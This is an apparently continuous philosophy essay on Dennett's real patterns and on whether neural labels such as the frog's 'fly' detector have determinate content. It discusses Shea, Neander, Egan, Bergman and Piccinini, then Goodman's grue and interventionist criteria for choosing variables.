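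Dennett imagines that Jones and Brown each interpret the behaviour of the same woman, Ella. Both predict her behaviour well over the years, but they sometimes disagree. For example, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If Brown is right, Jones can count his own error as noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting what Ella would order at a restaurant. There may be no pattern in who is right that either could use to improve his predictions. Dennett concludes that there can be two equally real patterns, with no deeper fact about which of them gives Ella's real beliefs. The choice between them would then be pragmatic.

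Suppose Jones and Brown each make 100 yes-or-no predictions about Ella. They agree on 80 and are right about 72 of those. They disagree on the other 20, and each is right about 10 of those, so each is right 82 times in total. Someone who knew both interpretations would be 90% confident when they agreed and would treat the rest as a coin toss. This third person can predict Ella at least as well as Jones or Brown without deciding what she believes in the disputed cases. That fits the idea that Ella has definite beliefs about many things but not about everything, though the tie between Jones and Brown doesn't rule out a better interpretation.

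The philosopher Donald Davidson also accepted Quine's indeterminacy of translation but thought it almost trivial. He compared two good interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, and Egan makes a similar comparison for contents. Dennett thinks Davidson's comparison fails because Jones and Brown can make different predictions, whereas switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius doesn't change any prediction about the weather.

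An older example of Dennett's is closer to the frog case. Two people agree exactly on what a device will do but interpret it as two different computing machines. Both think it sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are errors. Dennett holds that the question of which machine it really is has no answer. Biologists who agree on every snap and burst can likewise disagree about whether the lead pellet fooled the frog.

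Dennett doesn't think that every interpretation is acceptable. If Ella shoots herself after Jones predicted that she wouldn't, Jones could say that she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates because of a fantasy. An interpretation that needs many excuses like this no longer compresses the data, and Dennett counts it as refuted.

### Between Fodor and the eliminativists

Whether Jones and Brown's dispute has an answer depends on what produces the pattern in Ella's behaviour. Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are sentence-like structures in the brain. On this view, there is a clean pattern inside Ella's head, which slips and accidents partly hide, as the noise partly hides bar code in the frames. We could then in principle settle the dispute by finding out which sentences are there. Dennett accepts this, but says that his stronger kind of indeterminacy is possible if Fodor's explanation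 is wrong.

To show that there could be another explanation, Dennett made more frames in nearly the opposite way. He began with black dots scattered most densely around five centres, so that the dark areas faded gradually into the light ones. Then the program repeatedly placed a small window on the frame at random and gave all the dots in it the colour of the majority. This produced fairly sharp edges where there had been none. Dennett suspects that putting thoughts into words has a similar effect. Because words are discrete, a report of what someone believes is more definite than the state behind it.

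If Dennett is right about this, it is a reason to be careful with neural labels as well. "Fly" and "frog food" have different meanings in English, but it doesn't follow that anything in the frog's optic nerve corresponds to the difference.

Paul Churchland, an eliminativist about beliefs, agrees with Dennett that language creates much of this sharpness. But Churchland expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better than the one we describe in terms of beliefs that we will stop using the concept of belief altogether. Dennett grants that a description of every neuron would predict more, but it would also be close to a bit map, and few people would exchange an easy, fairly reliable method for one they could hardly ever use. At the other extreme, Richard Rorty held that the pattern is only in the eye of the beholder. Dennett replies that astrologers also see elaborate patterns, but none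 have got rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them to others.

Dennett's realism is weaker than Fodor's because he doesn't require a separate structure in the brain for each belief. It is stronger than Rorty's or Churchland's view because he takes the success of our predictions to be a fact about the people we predict. He argues against Fodor only that Fodor's explanation is one of several, and research on the brain could still support it.

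### Stricter tests

Dennett's test counts a great many patterns as real. James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter one in 2007. On their test, a real pattern must be *projectible*, meaning it supports predictions about cases not yet observed. It must also help compress some data, and there must be no simpler real pattern that reproduces those data in full. The last condition is meant to exclude patterns we could ignore without missing anything.

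Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, show that a string can count as a real pattern even if half of it is junk. They imagine three random strings of 200 megabytes each, written one after another and then repeated in the same order, for a total of 1,200 megabytes. The shortest description of the whole takes about 600 megabytes, because it has to list each random string once. The first string is a real pattern, since it occurs twice. Now add 200 megabytes of unrelated random digits to that string. The resulting 400-megabyte string is as helpful as the original for describing the data, and no simpler pattern can reproduce the data in full, since that takes about 600 megabytes. The longer string therefore also counts as a real pattern.

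Their remedy is to discard a pattern if a simpler one gives all the same information about the data. This excludes the string with the junk, but not Jones's pattern or Brown's. Bar code doesn't predict when the "noise" will come, and Brown's pattern isn't simpler than bar code, so neither can replace the other. Removing redundant patterns still leaves rivals that differ in complexity and in how much of the data they capture.

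Tyler Millhouse thinks that compression isn't enough to make a pattern real, because scientists often have to interpret a system before they can say which pattern it shows. As the Santa Fe Institute explains, he proposes that the more complex the interpretation has to be, the less real the pattern is likely to be. His example of a spurious pattern comes from researchers who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives. They wanted to warn neuroscientists against reading too much into their data.

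Putnam's rock does badly on this test. The machine that alternates between A and B is very simple, but to find it in the rock we need a list that assigns each of the rock's states to A or B, and the list gets longer every minute. The test also ranks the patterns in the toy cells sensibly. We can read A off cell 2 with one threshold and C off cell 1 with another, but we have to compare the two results to get B, so B is a slightly less real pattern in those cells than A or C. The test doesn't help with the frog, because "a burst means a fly" and "a burst means a small dark moving thing" are about equally simple interpretations.

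### Are all patterns real?

McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that no test of this kind can work. The chapter's main example is sea level. Mean sea level is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth spins. It is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because the Earth's gravity is uneven. It is also about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end. Oceanographers attribute local differences like this to factors such as tides, currents, wind and water density. The same measurements contain all these patterns, and researchers who study one treat the others as noise.

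Nobody has to choose between these patterns, and each has its own cause. But McAllister draws the much stronger conclusion that every possible pattern is present in every dataset with some amount of noise. Any series of numbers can be subtracted from a dataset of the same length, and the data are then the sum of that series and a remainder. Anyone who thinks that only some of these patterns reflect structures in the world needs a criterion for telling which ones do. McAllister requires that this criterion neither assume in advance what structures there are nor depend on our preferences.

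McAllister argues that neither predictive success nor brevity can determine which patterns are real. A pattern that fits new data worse than it fitted the old is still present in the new data, with more noise, and any limit on the permitted noise would be arbitrary. Which pattern gives the briefest description depends on the other causes at work. A pattern with a genuine cause might compress one dataset better than any other pattern, but if the other causes change, a spurious pattern might compress the next dataset better, even though the genuine cause is still acting. McAllister concludes that all patterns are real, because the world produces the whole of the data and so something in the world must produce each component.

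That last step seems wrong. If the sea is 5 metres above some reference level, we can write its height as 12 − 7, but this doesn't mean that one cause raised it by 12 metres and another lowered it by 7. When we subtract an arbitrary series from the data, the remainder contains the same series with its sign reversed because we put it there. The bulge at the equator is different, because it would shrink if the Earth spun more slowly. McAllister says the pattern itself is the evidence of a cause, which assumes that every term in every possible sum has a cause.

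Dennett can also reply that the limit for noise in the dot frames isn't arbitrary, because beyond the break-even point the pattern no longer shortens the description. And since he calls a pattern real *in some data*, he can accept that whether it is real changes when the data change. However, McAllister's example shows that the pattern that compresses a recording best need not reveal what caused it. Likewise, a label in neuroscience can summarise a cell's activity very efficiently and still leave out what drives the cell.

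Work by other philosophers can be used to reply to McAllister. Suñé and Martínez question his earlier claim that empirical datasets are incompressible, because photographs and sound recordings can be data and computers routinely compress them without loss. Ladyman's *Patterns All The Way Up*, a chapter in the same 2026 volume as McAllister's, adds the requirement that a real object show up in several independent ways. Physicists who doubted that atoms existed were persuaded when quite different methods gave the same number of them. McAllister mentions agreement between datasets as a possible criterion and refers to earlier papers that criticise it. The requirement is still useful for testing neural labels. If recordings suggest that some cells carry a variable, we can test whether altering those cells changes the behaviour that depends on it.

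### Rival labels for one population of cells

Dennett's test can now be applied to the toy cells. A full listing for cells 1 and 2 has eight numbers, one for each cell in each of the four conditions. With the variables A and B, cell 1 needs an equation with four numbers and cell 2 needs one with two, for a total of six. With B and C the total is also six, because the cells swap classes. With A and C both cells are pure, and the total is four. (These totals ignore the few bits needed to define a variable, which matter less the more cells there are.) All three descriptions are shorter than the listing, but the one with A and C is the shortest.

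The preference disappears if we add the third cell, which is pure for B. Whichever pair of variables we choose, two of the cells are pure and one is mixed, so the total is always 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 numbers, compared with twelve for the full listing. All three descriptions are therefore real patterns by Dennett's test, and they are equally short.

The three descriptions agree on every rate in every condition, so this tie doesn't produce indeterminacy. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, gives a similar example from physics. We can treat the density of a fluid as basic and calculate the mass of each region from it, or treat mass as basic and calculate density. The mathematics is the same either way, and physicists don't ask which is true. Wallace suggests that when descriptions tie for first place, we can use whichever suits the task, even if they seem incompatible.

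Real recordings are noisier, so researchers must also balance simplicity against errors. Livi's group did this by allowing each cell in the orbitofrontal cortex several variables but penalising every extra one. An analyst who gives each cell a single variable resembles Jones, and one who allows several resembles Brown. Both can be right about the cells, provided neither claims that whatever their description leaves out is only noise.

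Wallace also asks what calling a pattern real adds. A scientist who calls a useful pattern real will do the same experiments as a colleague who merely uses it. For cell labels, the word "real" at least excludes those that don't shorten the description of the recordings, because we learn nothing about the cells from them.

The 2026 volume also extends Dennett's idea to artificial networks. Its topics include whether large neural networks could genuinely understand anything, according to *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), a University of Arizona interview with co-editor Millhouse. A natural test would be whether a network has learned regularities that carry over to new cases, instead of memorising old ones. But a network could pass that test and still have features that fit several labels equally well.

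### From a pattern to a content

For the frog, suppose we record whether a fibre fires at each of 900 moments as various objects go past. The label "it fires for small dark moving things" might be wrong 1% of the time, and "it fires for flies" 10% of the time, mostly because the fibre also fires for pellets and scraps of meat. Listing the errors takes 73 bits for the first label and 422 for the second. Both labels are short, so both describe real patterns, though the first does so more efficiently. The two patterns are compatible facts about when the fibre fires.

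Neither fact settles whether the frog made a mistake about the pellet. In the pattern for flies, a burst at a pellet is an exception, which only makes the description longer. If the content is *fly*, the same burst is an error by the frog. We can't assume that an exception to the pattern is also an error. If a signal's content were whatever described its firing with the fewest exceptions, we could look for a description that covered each apparent mistake as well, and frogs would hardly ever be wrong. Content therefore requires a standard that a burst can fail to meet, in addition to a real pattern of covariation.

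Dennett uses more than covariation to attribute beliefs. When we take the intentional stance, we assume that a creature mostly does what makes sense given what it wants, and this supplies a standard of sorts. We could say that the frog wants flies and mistakes the pellet for one, or that it wants small dark moving things and correctly sees that the pellet is one. Both interpretations predict the same snap and differ only on whether the frog made an error, as in the case of the two people with the computing machine.

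In such a case, Dennett would presumably accept step (5) of the numbered argument, that no fact settles which content is right. His reason would be that both interpretations fit everything the frog does and that there is nothing else for them to be right or wrong about, not that experimenters can choose their variables. A realist can accept the whole account of patterns and still deny that there is nothing else, because the history of the frog's prey detectors, and how the frog uses them, may favour one interpretation even where both fit its present behaviour.

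## Realist replies: content fixed by causes, functions and use

When a frog's prey detector fires, the frog snaps. The snap usually brings it a meal, and those meals are part of why frogs with such detectors still exist. Realists about content think such facts settle which firings are accurate. They hold that an experimenter's choice of variables determines only which facts about a cell get described, while the cell's content is fixed by what makes it fire, what the firing leads to, and how the animal came to work that way. So realists can accept step (1) of the numbered argument, that labels depend on the analyst's variables, and still reject step (2), that only analysts' interests make one choice correct.

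To reject step (2), a realist has to find a fact, other than the theorist's goal, that determines which candidate content is correct, a choice Egan leaves to the theorist. Nicholas Shea has developed one of the most detailed proposals for what that fact is.

### A machine that finds its charger

Shea illustrates the proposal with a small machine that moves along a line and stops at a power source. Suppose the power source is at position 8. One part, t, holds the value 8, and another, r, changes with the machine's position. A third part holds the difference, t − r, and sets the speed of the wheels. At position 3 the difference is 5, so the machine moves right. At position 8 the difference is 0, so it stops and recharges.

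The account starts with *task functions*, the outcomes that a system produces robustly and that selection, learning, survival or design has stabilized. Reaching 8 is a task function of this machine, which gets there from any starting point and sets off again if someone pushes it back. It would have run down long ago if it had not kept reaching the power source. (Shea sets design aside, because a designer's intentions already have content.)

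Next come correlations. A state R carries information about a condition C if the probability of C given R differs from the probability of C overall:

P(C | R) ≠ P(C)

The correlation is *exploitable* if R consistently raises or consistently lowers the probability throughout some region, for a single underlying reason. Suppose a certain shade of green on meat is a sign of harmful bacteria, and leaves of the same shade happen to contain a toxin. Someone who learned about the meat and therefore avoids the leaves is right only by luck, because the two correlations have different explanations.

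This cannot fix a content by itself, because far too many correlations are exploitable. If there is a lamp at one end of the bench, r correlates with brightness as well as with position. Shea therefore adds that R represents C only if the correlation between them plays an *unmediated* role in a causal explanation of how the system performs its task functions. The role is mediated if the explanation works only when we add that C correlates with something else. Brightness can explain how the machine finds its charger only if we add that brightness varies with position. Position explains this without any such addition, so r represents position. If a fault makes r read 8 when the machine is at 6, the machine stops early and gets no power, and the error in r explains the failure.

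Shea also suggests asking which correlation would most improve the machine's performance if it were stronger, though this test is not infallible. If r matches the machine's position 95% of the time, raising this to 100% would get the machine to its charger more often. A closer match with brightness would help less, because brightness is an imperfect guide to position.

### The rat and the black dot

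In a reply to Egan, Shea applies the account to a rat in a maze. The rat is at location L when it sees some food elsewhere. It works out a route and sets off in a direction that takes it there efficiently, and the food reinforces the whole sequence. One of its place cells was firing at L. That firing correlates with at least three conditions:

- the rat is at L;
- there is a little black dot on the floor where the rat is;
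- certain visible features lie at certain angles to one another.

An experimenter could choose any of these as a variable and find that the cell responds to it. But only being at L caused the reinforcement, because a rat that sets off in that direction from L reaches the food. We can check this by changing one condition at a time while the rat makes the same move. The rat still reaches the food if we wipe the dot off the floor, but misses it if we start the rat somewhere else that has a dot. The dot, like the visible features, can help explain the reinforcement only if we add that a rat beside such a dot is probably at L.

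The visible features may well make the cell fire. That doesn't matter for Shea, whose test concerns the conditions that made the behaviour succeed, however the cell came to correlate with them.

### Is "unmediated" a matter of taste?

Egan objects that the word "unmediated" reintroduces the theorist's preferences. Flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects all cause the frog's fibre to fire. All three causal relations are objective, and she thinks none is more direct than the others. The frog exploits all three because they go together around a pond. An explanation that mentions nutritious objects is simpler, but only because Shea has already described the frog's task as getting nutrients. Egan argues that a theory of content that claims to rest on natural facts can't appeal to theorists' preference for simple, transparent explanations.

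Shea replies that "unmediated" describes the causal explanation of how the behaviour became established, not the link between the fibre and the world. Frogs survived because they swallowed flies, not because the objects they swallowed were black, and this is true whoever gives the explanation. Shea compares this with a set of scales. Large objects tend to be heavy, but an object's mass tips the scales, not its volume. Citing only the causes may also make an explanation easier to follow, but they would be the causes even if it didn't.

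This reply needs to be narrowed, because a fly's being small and dark did contribute to the frog's survival by making the fibre fire. Without the firing, the frog would not have snapped or eaten. Shea needs the claim that once the frog has snapped, the colour of its target makes no difference to whether it gets fed. That claim is true. If we keep the snap and replace the dark fly with a pale one, the frog still gets its meal, but if we replace the fly with a pellet, it doesn't. This difference between colour and food value doesn't depend on what a theorist wants to know. So Egan is right that the three correlations are equally objective, but they play different parts in what happens after the snap.

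Her charge has more force against another part of the account. A frog gains nothing from a poisonous fly and couldn't catch any fly without normal gravity, so these conditions also affected whether snapping benefited its ancestors. Shea leaves them out of the content, arguing that causal explanations capture general patterns and don't include every relevant detail. But Shea gives no general theory of which details to leave out, and a theorist's interests could easily influence that choice. Gravity is easier to exclude. Different fibres fire for flies in different places, and Shea argues that correlations that differ from one fibre to the next usually explain more about how the frog catches its prey. Gravity is the same for all the fibres, so this argument excludes it from the content. But whether there is a poisonous fly can differ from place to place, so the argument doesn't exclude *non-poisonous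 fly over there*.

Shea assumes that causal relations are objective. Shea also points out that if they turn out to depend on our interests, this is true in every science, so content is no less objective than anything else scientists study.

Egan also objects that Shea's causal explanation works without mentioning content. Shea answers that robust correlations don't explain why some outcomes count as successes. If an earthquake in a workshop happened to throw together a machine just like the one above, it would reliably travel to 8. But stopping at 6 wouldn't be a failure, because reaching 8 would not yet have kept this machine running, as it did the original.

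Egan could include that history in her theory proper and still decline to call it content. Shea thinks this leaves only a dispute about the word "representation", but Egan denies that the dispute is verbal. Step (2) depends less on the word than on whether the history picks out a condition that a firing can fail to meet. If Shea is right about the causes, the history picks out such a condition without any theorist having to choose it.

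### Indeterminate, but not up to the observer

Shea accepts that history leaves the content of the frog's signal indeterminate between *fly* and *flying nutritious object*, because both explain equally well why the snap became established. Even *fly* is not quite definite, since it might cover only one order of insects or other flying invertebrates too. Shea suggests "something flyish" as a loose label. The signal may have several closely related contents, or a single one that English words are too precise to express, in which case its content is coarse rather than strictly indeterminate.

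Both candidate contents make a firing at the lead pellet a mistake, but they give different results for the dangled scrap of meat, which could count as a flying nutritious object. On Shea's account, the pellet firing is a mistake, but there may be no fact about whether the meat firing is. A biologist's purpose, such as explaining how the frog's eye works or what the frog eats, can't make the pellet firing accurate or settle the question about the meat. Mount Everest's edge is indeterminate in the same way, though the summit is certainly part of the mountain. For Egan, the questions about the pellet and the meat both have answers, but only relative to a purpose.

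A state's content can become more determinate if an animal uses the state in more situations. People and many other animals have an internal measure of quantity that they use to compare groups of objects, flashes or tones. In a single comparison, the more numerous group of objects may also have the larger total surface area. But if someone has learned to choose the more numerous group across many kinds of things, only number explains all the rewards. Shea suggests that a simpler animal might use a similar measure just to follow the larger of two shoals of fish. The measure's content would then be more specific, such as how many members of the animal's own species are present.

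States that work together also limit one another's contents. In the experiment by Mante's team, a cue signalled whether monkeys should judge the colour or the motion of a field of dots. One state in a monkey's prefrontal cortex might represent that most of the dots are red, or that the colour density on the screen is mostly red. The state for the cue might represent that the reward depends on the colour of most dots, or on colour density. Shea argues that the monkey's choices make sense if both states concern the majority of dots or both concern density, but that a mixture explains them poorly. That leaves two of the four possible combinations, and nothing determines which of them is correct.

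Shea's verdict on the frog also depends on the philosophers' simplified version of the case, in which the signal's only use is to trigger a snap. Shea notes that an animal usually uses such an early visual signal for several purposes, and that this would favour a content like *little black thing*. The signal would then be accurate when it fires in response to a pellet. Physiologists could find out by tracing what else the fibres do, so the question is open for lack of evidence.

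### Neander's toads

Karen Neander, another realist who appeals to biological function, reached a different verdict in the closely related case of toads. Toads have cells called T5-2 in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain. As Egan reports, Neander argued from detailed neuroscientific work that the content of their firing is *moving wormlike stimulus at location x*. This fits the cells' response profile better than *fly* or *toad food*, because the cells fire at anything that looks like a moving worm, even if the toad can't eat it, but not at flies or other food that doesn't look like one.

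Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, explains the difference using a chain. The frog tracks small dark moving things in order to track flies, and it tracks flies in order to get food. Neander takes contents from the near end of this chain, which contains the features that make the cells fire. Ruth Millikan, whose work Shea builds on, takes them from the far end, which contains the conditions under which the behaviour benefits the frog. Near-end contents are more often true when the cell fires, but less useful to the animal when true than far-end contents are.

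Neander makes this choice mainly because the eye and brain of a frog that snaps at a pellet are working as they should, and she finds it strange to say that they have made an error. Shea replies that a system can also fail because its surroundings are unlike those in which it developed. Suppose a toad moves somewhere full of little black moving things that are not flies. It will snap all day and go hungry. If its cells represent only *little black moving thing*, every firing is accurate, and we can't explain the toad's failure by saying that it misrepresents what is there.

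Each approach has trouble stopping at a sensible point on the chain. If we look for the cause nearest to the firing, we reach the pattern of light on the retina, which no one thinks the frog's signal is about. Neander adds a principle to prevent this, but Bergman notes that many critics think it fails. At the other end, Neander gave the example of male hoverflies that chase females. A chase helps to produce descendants only if the female is fertile and survives long enough to lay eggs. If the content includes everything that allowed past chases to produce descendants, a male that chases an infertile female misrepresents her, which seems too demanding.

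Shea accepts an odd result of using success to fix content. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimus, which like the red of the sun and climb hills at dusk because of it. This keeps them away from their predators, the snorfs, which hunt only in the valleys. Kimus cannot detect snorfs, and Pietroski thinks they must be representing redness. On Shea's account, if kimus are simple enough, they represent the direction free of snorfs. Shea gives intuitions about such cases little weight, and says that ours probably come from imagining that kimus consciously see red.

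### Do the labels need telling apart?

Piccinini (2022), in *Situated Neural Representations*, also defends a realist view, on which we don't have to choose between the frog's three labels. He holds that a neural state represents whatever the nervous system uses it to track. The nervous system continuously simulates the body and its surroundings, acts on the simulation, and corrects it with feedback. Contents therefore need to be only as definite as the animal's behaviour requires. *Fly*, *food* and *small dark moving thing* differ in meaning in English, but for Piccinini this doesn't matter if they apply to the same things in the frog's ecological niche.

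Piccinini compares the content of neural states to the meaning of "jade", a word for two chemically different minerals. Before modern chemistry nobody knew there were two, but the word meant jade whichever mineral someone was looking at. A neural state can likewise represent what the animal uses it to track, even if that turns out to have more than one underlying nature.

This works well for *fly* and *undetached fly part*, which apply on exactly the same occasions. It is less convincing for the three usual candidates. A lead pellet from an experimenter is arguably not part of the frog's niche, so perhaps nobody has to say whether it fooled the frog. But real ponds presumably have drifting seeds and bits of dirt that look enough like prey to set off a snap. If so, the three labels don't all apply to the same things even within the niche.

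The frog is also a difficult case for Piccinini's account of error. An animal that takes a horse for a cow on a dark night will expect it to moo. It misrepresents the horse because it has another state, the one for horses, that would make better predictions, and with more evidence it should switch to that state. A frog that snaps at a pellet would be mistaken in this sense only if it had another state that fitted pellets better, and it may not have one.

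Piccinini thinks neuroscientists can discover the content of a group of neurons by finding out what it responds to most under good sensory conditions. Lettvin's group used nearly the same rule to name the frog's fibres, and we can't use either rule to determine whether firing at the pellet was an error.

### Does disagreement among realists support Egan?

These philosophers all accept the same experiments on frogs and toads, but their views imply different verdicts about particular firings. Bergman thinks the content really is indeterminate along the whole chain, from small dark things to food, which implies yet another set of verdicts.

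| What sets off the frog's fibre | Shea | Neander's approach | Bergman |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| A lead pellet | mistaken | accurate | no settled answer |
| A dangled scrap of meat | no settled answer | accurate | no settled answer |
| Nothing outside the frog | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |

Egan explains this by treating Neander's label as a convenient summary of what the toad's cells respond to, and says a theorist with a different question will want a different label. Shea's discussion of Neander seems to support Egan. The scientists Neander relies on wanted to discover how toads track prey, and Shea points out that explaining this is different from explaining why the toad's behaviour succeeds. If realists choose contents to suit what they want to explain, they are doing what Egan says theorists do.

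But a toad's cells could stand in two relations to the world at once, whether or not anyone studies them. They have the function of responding to wormlike movement, and their firing leads to behaviour that succeeds when there is food. A pellet that moves like a worm would satisfy the first condition but not the second. Shea and Neander may be disagreeing about which of these relations deserves to be called representation, and that question could be partly a matter of convenience even if both relations are objective.

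Theorists disagree about which contents a successful theory should assign to the frog, and Bergman thinks the best explanation is that there is no single right answer. Bergman compares this with vagueness. No fact settles exactly how tall a person has to be to count as tall, but "tall" still has a meaning, and some people clearly are tall. Bergman expects states used in inference, such as human beliefs, to have more determinate contents. Others still hope for a determinate answer in the simple cases too. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that existing accounts can't solve the problem and offers a new theory based on explanation.

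Some realists don't think a theory of content should appeal to success. Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science: Content without Function*, argues that cognitive scientists try to explain patterns of behaviour that we wouldn't expect by chance, whether or not the behaviour succeeds. For instance, people who have been subliminally shown the word "stamp" are more likely to write "lamp" when asked to name pieces of furniture, and it is hard to say what would make this a success or a failure. Shea replies that such priming effects depend on properties of the vehicles, not on their contents. He adds that "success" doesn't imply approval, since a murderer who stabs someone in the heart has also succeeded.

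So the disagreement is weak evidence for Egan's view, because we would also expect it if the facts were indeterminate or if philosophers were using one word for two relations. Her case would be stronger if people who wanted to explain the same thing, and agreed about all the causes, still had several contents to choose from. Shea thinks this happens with *fly* and *flying nutritious object*. Only a theorist's preference could favour one of those labels over the other, but either label gives the same verdict on the pellet.

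### What a readout can use

The toy cells show how use can narrow the candidates for what a cell represents. Each cell fires at either 5 or 15. Cell 1 follows C, and cell 2 follows A. A linear readout can use A or C but not B, whatever an experimenter calls the cells.

We can't infer what a readout does use from what it could use, so we have to add an animal to the example. Suppose the animal turns left when cell 2 fires faster than 10 and right otherwise, and that it learned to do this because left turns brought food when A was 1 and right turns brought food when A was 0. Suppose also that B is 1 on 80% of trials, whatever A is. Then when cell 2 fires fast, there is an 80% chance that C is 0, compared with 50% overall, so the cell carries information about C as well as A. But C can explain why the turns brought food only if we add that C usually differs from A, so its role in the explanation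 is mediated. On Shea's account, fast firing in cell 2 therefore represents that A is 1.

An experimenter who uses the variables B and C will describe this content as "B and C differ". If noise pushes cell 2 up to 12 when A is 0, the animal turns left and finds nothing, and both experimenters will count the firing as a mistake. Cell 1 correlates perfectly with C, and anyone can label it accordingly, but it plays no part in the turn and nothing in this example gives it a content.

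An animal that needed B would need another stage. One new cell could fire when cell 1's rate exceeds cell 2's by more than 5, another when cell 2's exceeds cell 1's by more than 5, and a final cell when either of those fires. Cell 1's rate minus cell 2's is 0, 10, 0 and −10 in the four conditions, so the final cell fires exactly when B is 1. If the animal learned to use the final cell to guide its turns, that cell would represent B, but cells 1 and 2 would not, because neither rate on its own changes the probability of B. The better explanation is that cells 1 and 2 carry C and A, and that the later stage compares them.

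One state can also have two contents if different systems use it. Shea gives the example of the worm *C. elegans*. Pressure on its front normally triggers a balancing reflex, which would get in the way when the worm pushes itself forward. The motor signal that drives the worm forward also cancels this reflex. The muscles use the signal as an instruction to move, and the reflex uses it as information that the worm is moving.

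Place cells show why a recording may not reveal how an animal uses a neural state. Cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together, so experimenters can work out from the recordings which places are close together. As Shea explains, Elisabeth Camp pointed out that the rat might use these firings only to add to a list of places it has moved between. In that case firing together would not represent nearness, but it would if the rat's brain used the joint firing, and the time it takes, to compare possible routes. Much of the data Shea cites is consistent with both possibilities, but there is presumably a fact about which one is true of the rat.

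Facts about readouts don't settle what A stands for. In the table, A is only a column of zeros and ones. In a laboratory, A = 1 might mean that the animal sees a striped picture, and stripes might always have meant food on the left. The wiring is the same whether the content is *stripes* or *food on the left*. Shea would look at what made left turns succeed, which was the food. But if two conditions were equally responsible for the reward, as with *fly* and *flying nutritious object*, no readout or history will determine which one is the content.

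Shea also excludes conditions that are too artificial to appear in a causal explanation. If a species of frog evolved eating only three species of fly, its signal correlates both with *fly* and with *species 1, species 2 or species 3*. Shea prefers *fly* because an arbitrary list is a poor candidate for a cause. This makes the content independent of theorists only if some ways of dividing up the world are better than others regardless of what anyone wants to explain.

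## Whether some variables are better than others apart from our interests

Shea's reply to Egan depends on the claim that, once the frog has snapped, the target's food value affects whether the frog gets a meal and its colour doesn't. But suppose someone calls an object *matched* if it is dark and nutritious, or pale and not nutritious, and describes targets by colour and matching. This loses no information, because an object is nutritious exactly when it is dark and matched, or pale and unmatched. A dark fly and a pale pellet are both matched. If the pellet replaces the fly, the target's colour changes but it is still matched, and the frog gets no meal. So in this vocabulary, the target's colour does affect whether the frog gets a meal.

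The variable "matched" seems contrived, but a realist has to explain what is wrong with it without appealing to biologists' interests.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this kind of trick famous in 1955. Philosophie.ch's *Counterfactuals and Grue* gives a version in which something is *grue* if it is green and has been observed, or blue and has not been observed. Every emerald observed so far has been green, and therefore also grue. We take this as evidence that all emeralds are green, but not that all emeralds are grue, which would make the unobserved ones blue. Goodman's riddle is how to justify treating the two conclusions differently.

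Goodman argued that whether a word needs a definition that mentions observation depends on which language we start from. We need such a definition for "grue" but not for "green", which is an obvious objection to "grue". But something is *bleen* if it is blue and observed, or green and unobserved. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue and observed, or bleen and unobserved", so they could make the same objection to "green".

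If everything is either green or blue, this has the same structure as the two-cell example. Let A be 1 for green things and B be 1 for observed things. Then C, which is 1 when A and B differ, is 1 for bleen things and 0 for grue things.

*Gruesome Counterfactuals* (Warren 2021) describes one of the most popular answers, which is that an observed emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but would not have been grue. This seems right, because looking at a stone doesn't change its colour. But a speaker of the other language could also correctly say that if the stone had gone unobserved and stayed grue, it would have been blue. The answer works only if we already know that the stone would have kept its colour but not its grueness. That is a causal fact, so the answer can't help anyone who doubts that causal facts are independent of vocabulary.

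### Natural properties

David Lewis proposed in 1983 that some properties are more *natural* than others, whatever language anyone speaks. On his view, the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of these. Green would then presumably be more natural than grue. The algebra that relates A, B and C is symmetrical, but the physics is not symmetrical if A is the colour of a light and B is the pitch of a tone.

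This would give realists what they need if they could find out which properties are natural. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, objects that there is no final physics to consult, and that philosophers end up relying on intuitions about what is natural. Applying the idea to biology also seems to require reducing biological properties to physical ones, and nobody knows whether *fly* or *flying nutritious object* would have the shorter definition in terms of mass and charge.

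A philosopher could instead defer to each science about which properties are natural at its own level. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, is wary of this because it comes close to just listing the variables scientists already use. Such deference can't refute step (2), the claim that only analysts' interests make one choice of variables correct, because the question is whether scientists' choices depend on anything besides their interests.

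Rice gives another reason not to treat the variables in successful models as natural. Scientists can only build models from the measurements, data and mathematics they have, a limit Rice calls the "tyranny of availability". The variables in a good model may therefore just be the best of those available. This seems especially relevant to neural labels, since experimenters often study location, colour and reward partly because these are easy to vary in a laboratory.

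### Variables we can change separately

Another approach starts from the idea that if one thing causes another, changing the first in the right way should change the second, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains. James Woodward developed this idea into *interventionism*. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong 2022) sets out his conditions for an ideal intervention. To find the effect of X on Y, we have to set X ourselves, overriding its usual causes. The intervention must affect Y only through X, and it must not be correlated with other causes of Y. For example, an experimenter testing whether stripes make an animal turn left could toss a coin to decide which picture to show, and would have to avoid changing the lighting along with the picture.

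In 2016 Woodward proposed criteria for choosing variables, and Rice lists seven. The most important here are that it should be clear what would happen if we changed the variable, that changing it should have unambiguous effects, and that we should be able to change it independently of the others. Woodward also recommends variables that satisfy the *causal Markov condition*, which implies that two variables are correlated only if one causes the other or they have a common cause. The remaining criteria favour relationships that are nearly deterministic and hold in many circumstances, and a set of variables that correctly represents what depends on what.

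Woodward ties these criteria to the goal of causal explanation, so they do depend on our interests. But Egan's theorists share that goal whether they are explaining a frog's niche or its eyes. Given that goal, whether a variable meets the criteria depends largely on the system.

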